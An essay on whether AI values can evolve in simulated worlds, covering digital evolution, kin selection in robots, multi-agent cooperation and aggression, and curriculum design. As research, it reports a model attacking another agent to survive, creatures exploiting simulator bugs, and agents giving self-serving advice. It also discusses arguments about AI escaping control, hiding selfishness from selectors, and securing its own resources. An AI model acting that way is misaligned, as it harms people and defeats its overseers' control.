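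Polyworld also used a fitness score written by Yaeger in some runs. Until a population could maintain its numbers by breeding, the program could create new organisms from those that scored highest for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. After that, selection depended only on survival and reproduction. Some populations never needed the score, but others entered this later stage with dispositions it had already favoured.

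A later version, described in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), controls population size differently. Every behaviour uses more energy as the population approaches its upper limit and less as it approaches its lower limit. This keeps the population within its limits, but it may also favour less active organisms when the world is crowded.

### Loopholes in the physics

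The strongest argument on the other side is that designers often don't get what they expect from the worlds they build. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers whose programs had surprised them. They concluded that well-built simulations "do not blindly reflect the desires and biases of their creators".

Several of the surprises came from flaws in simulated physics. Karl Sims wanted to evolve swimming creatures, but his program calculated fast movements inaccurately. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Later, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved tiny bodies, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator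 pushed those cells back up, and the robots used the push to vibrate across the floor.

Sims and Cheney neither foresaw nor wanted these results, so Lehman and colleagues are right that evolution does more than carry out a designer's wishes. But both behaviours depended entirely on details of the program and disappeared when the researchers fixed it. Behaviour also depends on the simulated world when the physics works properly. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* notes that the behaviour of many evolved creatures owed as much to accurately modelled surroundings as to their controllers.

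The repairs also bring back the designer's preferences, as does adjusting a survival rule after seeing its results. Sims corrected his program because he wanted creatures that really swam. After several rounds of such corrections, the surviving behaviours are ones the researcher was willing to accept. Readers can easily miss this selection because published papers usually describe only the final version of a world.

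How a body or genome is encoded can matter as much as the physics. In a creature evolved by Peter Krcah, mutation could shrink body parts but never delete them, so a useless block survived as a tiny fin. In another simulation, Aevol, some populations kept releasing a substance that helped their neighbours even after researchers increased the fitness penalty for doing so. The genes for releasing it often overlapped with genes essential to the organism's metabolism, so a mutation that stopped the helping was likely to do other damage. The helping therefore persisted partly because the genetic code allowed genes to overlap.

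### Worlds in which reproduction never starts

The designers of these simulations built in the agents' ability to reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether self-copying programs would arise from random code. Their main experiment began with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two programs at random, ran the pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the halves. There was no score and no instruction to copy a whole program.

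Whether copying arose depended on the programming language and the layout of memory:

| Language and layout | Result |
|---|---|
| BFF, an extension of the minimal language Brainfuck | Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs |
| A version of Forth, in pairs of programs | They took over in almost all runs, usually within 1,000 rounds |
| The same instructions adapted to one long strip of memory | None arose, although a hand-written copier spread |
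| A different version of Forth on the long strip | They generally arose after about 180 billion instructions |
| The instruction sets of two real processors, the Z80 and the 8080 | They arose |
| SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, and a variant of it | None arose in billions of executions, although hand-written copiers spread |

One likely reason is the length of the shortest program that can copy itself. In the first version of Forth, a single byte is enough, and the chance of drawing any particular byte at random is 1 in 256. The shortest copier the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long for SUBLEQ and 25 for its variant. The chance of drawing a particular sequence of 25 bytes is 1 in 256²⁵, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Other sequences might also work, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not think length is the only factor.

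They also argued that copying programs arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. Members of the same Google team have since revised this claim. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a new test that can detect a self-copying program before it spreads. Interacting programs produced their first copier after an average of 5 million programs tested, compared with 29 million when the researchers drew every byte at random. But the random programs took only 450,000 tests when an average of half their bytes were working instructions, and 94,000 when the researchers also added the number 64 to the set they drew instructions from. Each program is 64 bytes long, so that number can direct the copy to the right place in the neighbouring program.

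The designer's choice of random bytes changed the average wait about 300-fold, even without any interaction between programs. Copiers could still take over the population only if programs interacted.

A program that copies itself is not yet an agent with values, but selection needs something that reproduces, so no values can evolve in a world where copying never starts. The choice of SUBLEQ had an effect that its designers did not necessarily prefer, since nobody chose the language to prevent reproduction. In the work with Forth, by contrast, the researchers were looking for copiers, and when their first instruction set produced none on the long strip, they studied one that did.

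*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts *Computational Life* with much earlier experiments by the mathematician Nils Barricelli. In *Computational Life*, a fixed interpreter determines what each instruction does, while Barricelli's "norms" define the rules of interaction. Barricelli's approach still requires a designer's choice, but of norms rather than an interpreter.

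### Whether larger and richer worlds dilute the designer's choices

A defender of evolved values can reply that all these worlds are small and simple, so each rule has a large effect. In a world as big and varied as the Earth, thousands of influences would act at once, and no single design choice would decide the outcome.

Some of the beach results support this. Populations that started with 128 agents evolved inland foraging as reliably as those that started with 8,192, because their numbers became similar within 50,000 steps. Mutation size also made little difference across a middle range that spanned more than a factor of ten. Neural network size mattered on the 256 grid, where all populations with the smallest networks and half of those with the largest died out. On the 512 grid, both kinds foraged reliably. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, reports Walsman's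 explanation that a larger population is less likely to die out through an early accident and has more time to recover.

When chance matters less, however, the effects of the designer's choices can become easier to see. In the variance test described earlier, the choice between sighted and blind agents accounts for about 14% of the variance in attack rates on the 128 grid and 19% on the 256 grid, but 99% on the 512 grid and 94% on the 1,024 grid. These figures are rough because there were only eight runs at each size, but they point in the opposite direction from the dilution argument.

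The size of the world is also a design choice, and a large world can produce different results from a set of small ones with the same total area. Bejjani and colleagues compared four worlds of width 512, 16 of width 256 and 64 of width 128, so that each group had the same total area and number of starting agents. When agents had compasses, foraging evolved in all four of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle ones, but unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out.

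*JaxLife* provides a case closer to values. Its agents can send messages, and its designers measured how strongly these affected what the receivers did. The effect generally grew during a run, but with 256 agents it stayed close to zero. The designers suggest that agents may have learned to ignore messages when too many came from unpredictable senders. If so, the agents' willingness to listen still depended on the design, because a larger population reduced it.

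Richer worlds also require designers to make more decisions, each of which can affect the outcome. JaxLife's designers added robots that agents can program. They let the robots act several times for each turn an agent takes and gave them no need for energy, to imitate the advantages of machines. They left out the evolution of basic movement and perception because they were interested in what sets humans apart from other animals, and they called their view of evolution anthropocentric.

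Adding design choices reduces the influence of each one, but not necessarily the designer's total influence. Suppose *n* independent choices contribute equally to the differences between designs, and together account for a share *H* of the variance in a value. Each choice then accounts for *H*/*n*. With 100 choices and *H* = 0.8, each choice explains only 0.8% of the variance, but together they explain 80%.

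The dilution argument is stronger as a claim about what the designer wants. If hundreds of settings interact, a designer can hardly predict how each will affect the agents' values, and most settings will reflect no preference of the designer's about those values. In the beach simulations, the researchers could not even reliably repeat a run they liked, because small rounding differences in the graphics processors meant that the same random seed did not always give the same result. They could still save the agents from a run and use those.

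A designer's ignorance of how a world shapes values may also be temporary. Walsman told John that his team wants to find out what agents and environments need for particular behaviours to emerge. He does not know whether something as capable as an octopus would require an enormous world or could evolve in a "relatively small but well-designed environment". As researchers learn more, a designer could more easily choose a world for the values it tends to produce.

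## When cooperation or aggression evolves

Many people who want AI values to evolve hope in particular that agents left to live together will come to care for one another, and eventually for humans. The essay *Morality as Cooperation Part I* starts from the difficulty of controlling an agent cleverer than its makers and looks to cooperation instead, with human civilisation as the model. The hope has some basis, because biologists have known for decades that selection can favour helping. But selection favours helping only under certain conditions, and in a simulated world someone has to choose the settings that create them.

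*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010) distinguishes cooperation, which increases the reproduction of both helper and recipient, from altruism, which reduces the helper's own reproduction. Altruism is closer to what people usually mean by care, but it is harder to explain, because a gene that makes its carriers have fewer offspring should disappear.

### Hamilton's rule

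In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the inequality that Bloomin's reward sharing reproduces. A gene for altruism can nevertheless spread when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene because the two share ancestors. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

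Some long-tailed tits, for example, help to raise chicks that are not their own. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) found that this lowers the helpers' chances of survival. To see how a gene for such help could spread, suppose that 100 birds with a rare helping gene each help a brother. Together they raise 40 fewer chicks of their own, and their brothers raise 100 more. Each of the 40 chicks would have had a one in two chance of inheriting the gene, so 20 copies are lost. A brother also has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, and passes it to half his chicks if he does, so the 100 extra chicks carry 25 copies. The gene gains five copies overall. The rule gives the same result, since 0.5 × 1 is greater than 0.4.

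If the same birds help cousins instead, the 100 extra chicks carry only about six copies of the gene. The gene then declines, even though the birds are just as generous as before.

### Five hundred populations of robots

Biologists can rarely measure *b* and *c* in animals. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by simulating small wheeled robots and setting both numbers themselves. Eight robots shared an arena with eight food items, which they could push to a white wall for points. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot, and one of its outputs determined whether the robot kept or shared the points for an item it delivered. It received *c* points if it kept them and nothing if it shared them, in which case the other seven robots divided *b* points equally.

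Each population had 200 such groups, or 1,600 robots, and evolved for 500 generations from random networks. A robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its points, so selection used an explicit fitness measure. Waibel and his co-authors controlled relatedness by cloning. Eight clones in a group gave a relatedness of 1, seven clones and one other robot gave about 0.75, and eight robots drawn at random gave 0. Two other mixtures gave about 0.5 and 0.25. They combined these five values with five cost-to-benefit ratios, the lowest being 0.01, and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times.

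Altruism, measured as the share of delivered food that robots gave away, followed the rule closely:

- Where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, robots came to share most of their food.
- Where *r* was smaller than *c*/*b*, they came to share very little.
- Where the two were equal, the average stayed near its starting level of one half, but individual populations drifted far apart. The variation among them was more than ten times as great as in the other cases.

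The rule held even though single mutations often had large effects on behaviour, which violates an assumption of Hamilton's original derivation.

By the variance test, chance mattered a great deal at the threshold and very little away from it. The experimenters determined which side of the threshold a population was on by setting *r*, *b* and *c*. They also stopped robots from favouring their relatives by making all robots look alike, placing them at random and giving them no memory. Anyone who knew *r*, *b* and *c* could have predicted whether sharing or keeping would evolve, even though nobody wrote either behaviour into the networks. Waibel and colleagues needed both selfish and altruistic populations to test the theory, so they did not choose their settings out of a preference for either, but a designer who wanted altruists could have used the same settings to get them.

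Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even when sharing gave the group 100 times what the giver lost. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evolved agents will care about humans, because people and software agents have no common ancestors. Such agents therefore have no kinship-based reason to help people unless a designer builds in a substitute.

### Evolved societies of thieves

Animals also help non-relatives, often because the recipient may return the favour or because others are watching. In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) tested whether kinship, memory or reputation would produce ethical behaviour in a less tightly controlled world. They put 200 agents on a 30 × 30 grid where food kept appearing at random. Agents could wander, forage, steal or share, and each had five to seven rules of the form "if the closest agent is younger than 10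 and my health is below 20, steal". Children inherited a mixture of their parents' rules, with occasional mutations. Each run lasted 20,000 rounds.

Spronck and Berendsen did not score the agents, which had to stay alive and find a mate. In the basic version, they became thieves. The arithmetic of the world makes this unsurprising, because a theft brought in 25 units of health, a foraging trip brought in at most 20, and nobody punished thieves. Spronck and Berendsen then changed the agents in several ways:

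| Version of the society | Share of actions that were thefts | Share of actions that were gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, with a built-in instinct to feed them | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, no instinct, 900 starting agents, stealing impossible | None | 15.5% |
| Agents remember who gave to them and who stole from them | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Public reputation that follows an agent's record | 35.0% | 0.2% |
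| Public reputation, where one gift makes an agent "friendly" for life | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Public reputation, where one theft makes an agent "hostile" for life | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The figures are averages of 20 runs and leave out the feeding that the built-in instinct caused.

The 15.5% is weaker evidence for the effect of family ties than it looks, because it comes only from the few societies that survived. When Spronck and Berendsen first made children too weak to survive alone, all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. They then removed stealing and filled every cell with an agent at the start, and 1,980 of 2,000 societies still died out. The table shows the other 20. A society could last only if its parents happened to feed their children, so nearly any survivor would show sharing. In the version where parents fed their children by instinct, almost no further generosity evolved.

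Memory reduced theft somewhat but did not lead to gifts. Spronck and Berendsen suggest that agents lived too briefly and moved too much to meet the same neighbour often. Public reputation produced noticeable sharing only when a single gift earned a lifelong good name, and even then the amount of sharing varied widely between runs. When a single theft instead earned a lifelong bad name, agents evolved to rob known thieves, who then often died before they could mate. Theft fell by more than half, but generosity did not increase.

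Spronck and Berendsen conclude that good morals may well be a product of evolution in a society as complex as ours. Their experiments show that altruism can evolve, but they show at least as clearly that it did not evolve by default, and that a rule about how long a reputation lasts could determine whether it appeared at all. Spronck and Berendsen had the impression that ethical behaviour is harder to evolve than it seems.

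### Cooperation between self-interested strangers

Robots without memory cannot return favours. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), such robots evolved for 500 generations, paired either with clones of themselves or with random partners. The clones often helped each other, but those paired at random helped less than they would have by accident, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

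Agents that remember past rounds can do better, at least in theory. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. After every round there is a chance *δ* that they will meet again. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *δ*) points, while one who defects now can expect 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation yields at least as many points when *δ* is one third or more. But constant defection by both players is also stable, and self-interested learners usually end up there.

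In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to collect as many points as possible for themselves in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a wide variety of fixed strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents did not know whom they were facing. Under these conditions, the learners came to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents who their opponent was, the learners ended in mutual defection.

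The agents come to cooperate through mutual extortion. Playing against many strategies teaches an agent to work out how its opponent plays during the game and adapt. This adaptability opens it to extortion, because an opponent can behave so that the agent's best response is to cooperate while the opponent takes the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

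This is among the most encouraging results for people who hope goodwill can evolve, because selfish learners became cooperative without being rewarded for kindness. But Weis and colleagues chose the pool of opponents, and they were looking for a method that leads to cooperation. The agents also did not learn to value their partners' welfare. When the researchers froze an adaptable agent so it could no longer learn between games, a new agent trained against it learned to exploit it. The cooperation depended on each side being able to put pressure on the other. People facing much more capable agents might be in the frozen agent's position.

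Cooperation may be sturdier when agents understand others better. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) describes a strategy that reasons about other players' minds. It beat older strategies in an evolutionary contest and sustained cooperation in a wider range of settings. It worked when games repeated and when players met only once but others could watch. Whether agents meet again and who can watch them are still properties of the world, and a person had designed the winning strategy before the evolution began.

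### Scarcity and attack

Worlds can also encourage violence. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran an influential early test of this at DeepMind, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their agents learned by reinforcement rather than evolution, but nobody rewarded them for attacking or for keeping the peace.

In the game Gathering, two agents earned one point for each apple they collected. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, but an agent had all the apples to itself while its rival was gone. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a rival stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer.

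In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey. The wolf that caught it received a reward, but if the other wolf was within a certain distance, both received a larger one. The wolves hunted together more when the researchers increased either that distance or the bonus for a joint capture. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and that hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. This is evidence that greater capability alone does not make agents kinder. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative in both games.

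Scarcity made agents more aggressive in Gathering, but in Spronck and Berendsen's world agents stole more when food was more abundant. The difference is probably due to what an attacker gains. In Gathering, an attack gives the attacker exclusive access to apples, which is worth little when they grow back faster than one agent can pick them. In Spronck and Berendsen's world, a theft always brought in more than a foraging trip, and more food probably meant more neighbours to rob. The effect of scarcity therefore depends on other rules that the designer also chose.

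More recent experiments have put language models into similar worlds. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Every step used energy, and an agent could share its energy or kill the other agent and take theirs. The instructions described the world without telling agents to survive. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the two Claude models and three other OpenAI models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

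When Masumori and Ikegami called the scenario a "game" in the instructions, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model and wording. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. The models are also no longer current. Still, the contrast between models shows that the same scarcity can lead to killing or sharing depending on the starting agents, which are part of the design.

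Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, changed the agents' stated goal instead. Five small language models spent energy on every word they produced, earned it by answering exam questions and shut down when they had none left. Only a donation could restart them. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. With the group goal, agents began donating energy to restart others, and sometimes shut down themselves as a result. Agents rarely chose sabotage even when the rules allowed it, although in the competitive version some gave others self-serving advice. The donations followed a change in the researchers' instructions, though an observer who saw only the donations might think altruism had evolved.

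### A contest between four moral types

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, also circulated as *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) let moral outlooks compete directly. Eight agents, each controlled by a language model, lived as prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They could gather plants, hunt, talk, give food, rob, fight and have children. Hunting was dangerous for a lone agent but safer and more successful in a group. The researchers gave two agents each of four moral types:

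- *Universal* agents help everyone and harm nobody, even those who exploit them.
- *Reciprocal* agents help those who treat others well in return.
- *Kin-focused* agents help only their family.
- *Selfish* agents help nobody, though they do want to reproduce.

Children always had the same type as their parents. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in four settings and counted how often each type still had living members at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

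| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types, two rounds of talk before acting | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Only one round of talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. They describe two mechanisms that they had not programmed. When food was scarce, selfish agents saw one another as rivals and attacked each other first. Judging whom to trust also took time and led to mistakes. Universal agents avoided both by helping everybody, which may explain why they survived every run in which types were hidden.

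The totals support the general conclusion, since universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish ones in only four. But in the first setting, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. Families did best in that setting but died out in all eight runs with scarce food or less talk, a contrast that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Smaller differences, such as three survivals against two in four runs, are weak evidence. The settings for food, conversation and the visibility of types helped determine which morality survived.

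The definition of selfishness also affected the result. Newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from their parents. Zhou and colleagues had to decide whether selfish agents would care for their young. They decided against it because selfish agents would otherwise have been too similar to the kin-focused type. This choice put selfish families at a serious disadvantage from the start.

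Above all, no new morality could evolve. The researchers adapted the four types from the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of moral concern, and there was no mutation to produce a fifth. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents follow their assigned outlook, and that what emerges is which outlook comes to dominate. This is a reasonable way to study why some human moralities last, but it provides little evidence about whether agents would invent a morality that nobody gave them.

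### Blind selection and domestication

In these experiments, the designers set the conditions for kindness. If nobody does, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects natural selection to produce selfish and power-seeking AI, since it usually produces selfish creatures. He argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems satisfies the three basic conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some spread more than others, and new systems inherit traits from old ones.

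In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders chose gentle parents and often killed dogs that attacked people. The result depends on who or what does the selecting. Selection is blind when animals compete for food and mates without anyone's guidance, and it then usually favors self-preservation and acquiring resources. When humans control reproduction, which is the usual biological test of domestication, traits spread because humans want them. Boudry and Friederich think AI is closer to the dogs, since people decide which systems to build, release and discontinue.

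They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing power and money, the systems would "go feral", and selection could then make them selfish and dangerous.

By their argument, people who hope for evolved values must choose between blind selection and domestication. Blind selection keeps human preferences out of the choice of parents but tends to produce selfishness. Domestication can produce gentle agents, but only because their breeders wanted gentleness.

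The choice is not quite so stark, because blind selection sometimes favours altruism. Boudry and Friederich mention insects that die defending their colony and parents who risk their lives for their young, both of which fit Hamilton's rule. Simulated worlds can also fall between the two cases, as the imagined shepherd's estate does, when somebody designs the conditions for breeding but nobody picks the parents.

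Domestication also has a weakness that Darwin pointed out in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." An AI system that understood how people were selecting might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. They add that natural selection could be the cause only if deception built up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair defence against Hendrycks, whose argument is about natural selection. It does less to show that domestication is safe, because hidden selfishness from another source would be just as dangerous, and designers who judge only by behaviour might keep it.

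Commercial competition could also weaken the breeders' control. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI has many more uses and that its designers understand its inner workings less well. They compare today's AI developers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about genes and sometimes accidentally produced poisonous crops.

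### Who arranges the dependence

Supporters of organic alignment would say that this leaves out agents that need one another, which would be neither selfish competitors nor obedient pets. Softmax says that individuals in groups with "mutual interdependence" take on the flourishing of the whole group as a shared goal. Even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate if harming a partner means losing something that only the partner can provide, and this doesn't require kinship or a breeder.

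*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes earlier experiments by Waibel and his colleagues in which groups of ten robots pushed tokens to a wall. A light token needed only one robot and earned a point for that robot alone. A heavy token needed at least two and earned a point for every robot in the group, including those that hadn't pushed it. When the arena contained only heavy tokens, the robots evolved to push them together. When it contained both kinds, groups of relatives still worked together on the heavy tokens, but unrelated robots went for the light ones, even though a heavy token earned the group ten times as many points.

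Mutual dependence did lead to cooperation, as Softmax would predict. The experimenters created that dependence by leaving out the light tokens, and when they added the tokens, cooperation broke down among unrelated robots. Metta AI, the open-source project from which Softmax's approach grew, creates dependence more directly, through reward sharing. Emergent Machine Ethics would also have people create some of the dependence, by limiting computing power and communication.

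An agent that always depends on its partners could evolve affection for them. That affection would be a proxy drive, and the agent might act on it even when helping brought no advantage. This is probably the best reason to think that evolved cooperation could become real care. But a proxy drive lasts only as long as selection maintains it or has not yet removed it. If agents stopped needing their partners and kept evolving, and affection still put them at a disadvantage, those with less of it would gradually replace the rest.

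Outside a simulation, no single person arranges who depends on whom. Human economies developed without a designer, and they make strangers useful to each other on an enormous scale. For the same to happen between AI systems and people, each would have to depend on the other. People can keep AI systems dependent on them by controlling electricity, repairs, computing power or legal permission to operate. Whoever controls these things also influences which behaviour is rewarded, and can use that influence to get the values they want. An AI system that learned to secure its own electricity and repairs would no longer depend on people for them, much like an unrelated robot that has just found a light token.

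## Choosing the curriculum and defining novelty

In the experiments described so far, people built the worlds and decided which ones to keep. A designer can instead give both jobs to a program that invents new worlds or tasks while the agents train. Somebody still has to give the program a rule for which tasks to keep, even though nobody picks each task and the designer's influence therefore seems smaller. The program needs this rule because it can produce far more tasks than the agents have time for, and many of them are too easy or impossible.

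### Obstacle courses and walkers that change together

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, paired simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses and let both change. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. *New courses.* The program makes random changes to courses whose walkers already do well, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
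2. *Training.* Each walker practises on its own course.
3. *Transfer.* The program tests walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Fixed limits on difficulty determine which courses survive. A course can produce variants only once its walker scores 200. The program discards a new course as too hard if the walker that would train on it scores below 50, and as too easy if the walker scores above 300. When too many courses pass, Wang and colleagues' general algorithm gives priority to the most novel, but in their account of the walking experiment they admit those with the lowest scores first.

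The method worked well. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three of POET's difficult courses, the best of five attempts on each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counted as success. Without transfer between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class. In one case of transfer, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy moved to a course with stumps learned to stand up and jump over them, then replaced the original on flat ground. Its gait eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the crouch.

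These experiments also show that a curriculum can change what agents do even when the scoring rules stay the same. At each step, a walker earned points for moving forward, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. If it fell, it lost 100 points. Walkers that trained only on a hard course learned to stand still in front of the obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. POET's walkers faced the same penalty but had practised on easier courses, and they crossed the obstacles. This difference may reflect skill more than values, though an observer might describe it as timidity or boldness. A walker that cannot jump scores better by stopping than by trying to cross and falling.

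A walker could learn only a narrow range of goals. Every course used the same reward, every walker had the same body, and each type of obstacle had a maximum size. Wang and colleagues acknowledged these limits and suggested that later versions could vary the reward as well as the course.

The original POET judged how new a course was by hand-picked features, such as the roughness of the ground. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, objected that such features confine a system to "prescripted possibilities". Their replacement counts a course as new if it changes how the walkers rank. Suppose the program ranks three walkers, giving the best 0.5, the middle one 0 and the worst −0.5. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it steps over stumps easily and comes first there. If the order of all three reverses between flat ground and stumps,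 the ranks change from (0.5, 0, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and the distance between the two courses is √2, or about 1.41. A gentle slope that leaves the order unchanged has a distance of zero from flat ground.

This measure needs no list of obstacles, so it can work in many kinds of world. But it still depends on the designer's score, because the score determines the ranks. If the score measured only how much food agents gathered, a situation that separated honest agents from dishonest ones would count as new only if honesty affected how much they gathered.

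### Choosing worlds by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 are arbitrary, and a different kind of task would need different ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a rule that adjusts to the agent. The developer supplies a world with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program fills them in. It looks for worlds where the agent's *regret* is high. Regret is the best achievable score in a world minus the agent's score there:

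Regret(*π*, *θ*) = max over *π′* of *U*(*π′*, *θ*) − *U*(*π*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the settings of the world, *π* for the agent's way of behaving, and *U* for the score. Regret is zero in a world the agent has mastered, and also in an impossible world, because no agent could do better there.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in a new maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains both agents alongside a third network that builds the mazes. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average. The builder and the second agent learn to increase this difference, and the first agent learns to reduce it.

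An invented example with three mazes shows how the rule works:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret | Second agent's best score | PAIRED's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 85 | 5 | 88 | 3 |
| Hard | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that minimized the agent's score would choose the maze with the walled-off goal, where the agent can learn nothing. Regret is highest in the hard maze, and so is PAIRED's estimate of it, although that estimate is only half the true figure. But if the second agent also scored 20 in the hard maze, the estimate there would fall to zero and PAIRED would choose the easy maze.

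Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on human-designed mazes the agents had never seen. Agents trained with PAIRED solved the two hardest mazes in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained on the mazes where they scored lowest solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

The designer of such a system still fixes the space of possible worlds, the score inside each one and the rule for choosing among them. These choices affect each other. Suppose an agent scores 20 in the hard maze and can score more only by stealing a key from another creature. If the designer never thought about theft, the curriculum will teach it. If the designer deducts 70 points for theft, a thief can score at most 10, so the best achievable score is the 20 the agent already has. Its regret is then zero, so the program chooses the easy maze and the agent no longer practises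 stealing.

### How the choice of worlds affects attitudes to risk

The rule for choosing worlds can affect how much risk agents will take, even though it seems to be the most technical of these decisions. Dennis and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, choosing such a rule is equivalent to choosing how to rank ways of behaving when the agent does not know which world it is in. Two examples adapted from their paper illustrate this.

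In the first example there are five worlds, and the best achievable score in each is 100. A steady agent scores 75 everywhere, while a gambling agent scores 100 in four worlds and 0 in the fifth. In the other example there are two worlds. A timid agent scores 0 in both, while a bold one scores 100 in one and −1 in the other, where the best achievable score is 0. Each rule favours a different combination of agents:

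| Worlds that the program chooses | Steady or gambling? | Timid or bold? |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | Gambling (average score 80, against 75) | Bold (average score 49.5, against 0) |
| Those where the agent scores lowest | Steady (lowest score 75, against 0) | Timid (lowest score 0, against −1) |
| Those where the agent's regret is highest | Steady (highest regret 25, against 100) | Bold (highest regret 1, against 100) |

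These results assume that training finds the best behaviour under each rule, which real training may not do. Still, a willingness to gamble is a value, and here it depends on how a program picks worlds. Dennis and colleagues recommend regret partly because it favours agents that succeed wherever success is possible, provided that success and failure are clearly different. That is a preference about how agents should behave, although it is about competence rather than morality.

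### Who decides what counts as new

A designer can also drop the task score and select agents for doing something new. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) found that this method, *novelty search*, solved maze and walking tasks better than selection for progress towards the goal. A robot that earns points for distance may learn to fall as far forward as it can and never improve on that. If it earns points for novelty, it soon runs out of new ways to fall and has to try taking steps.

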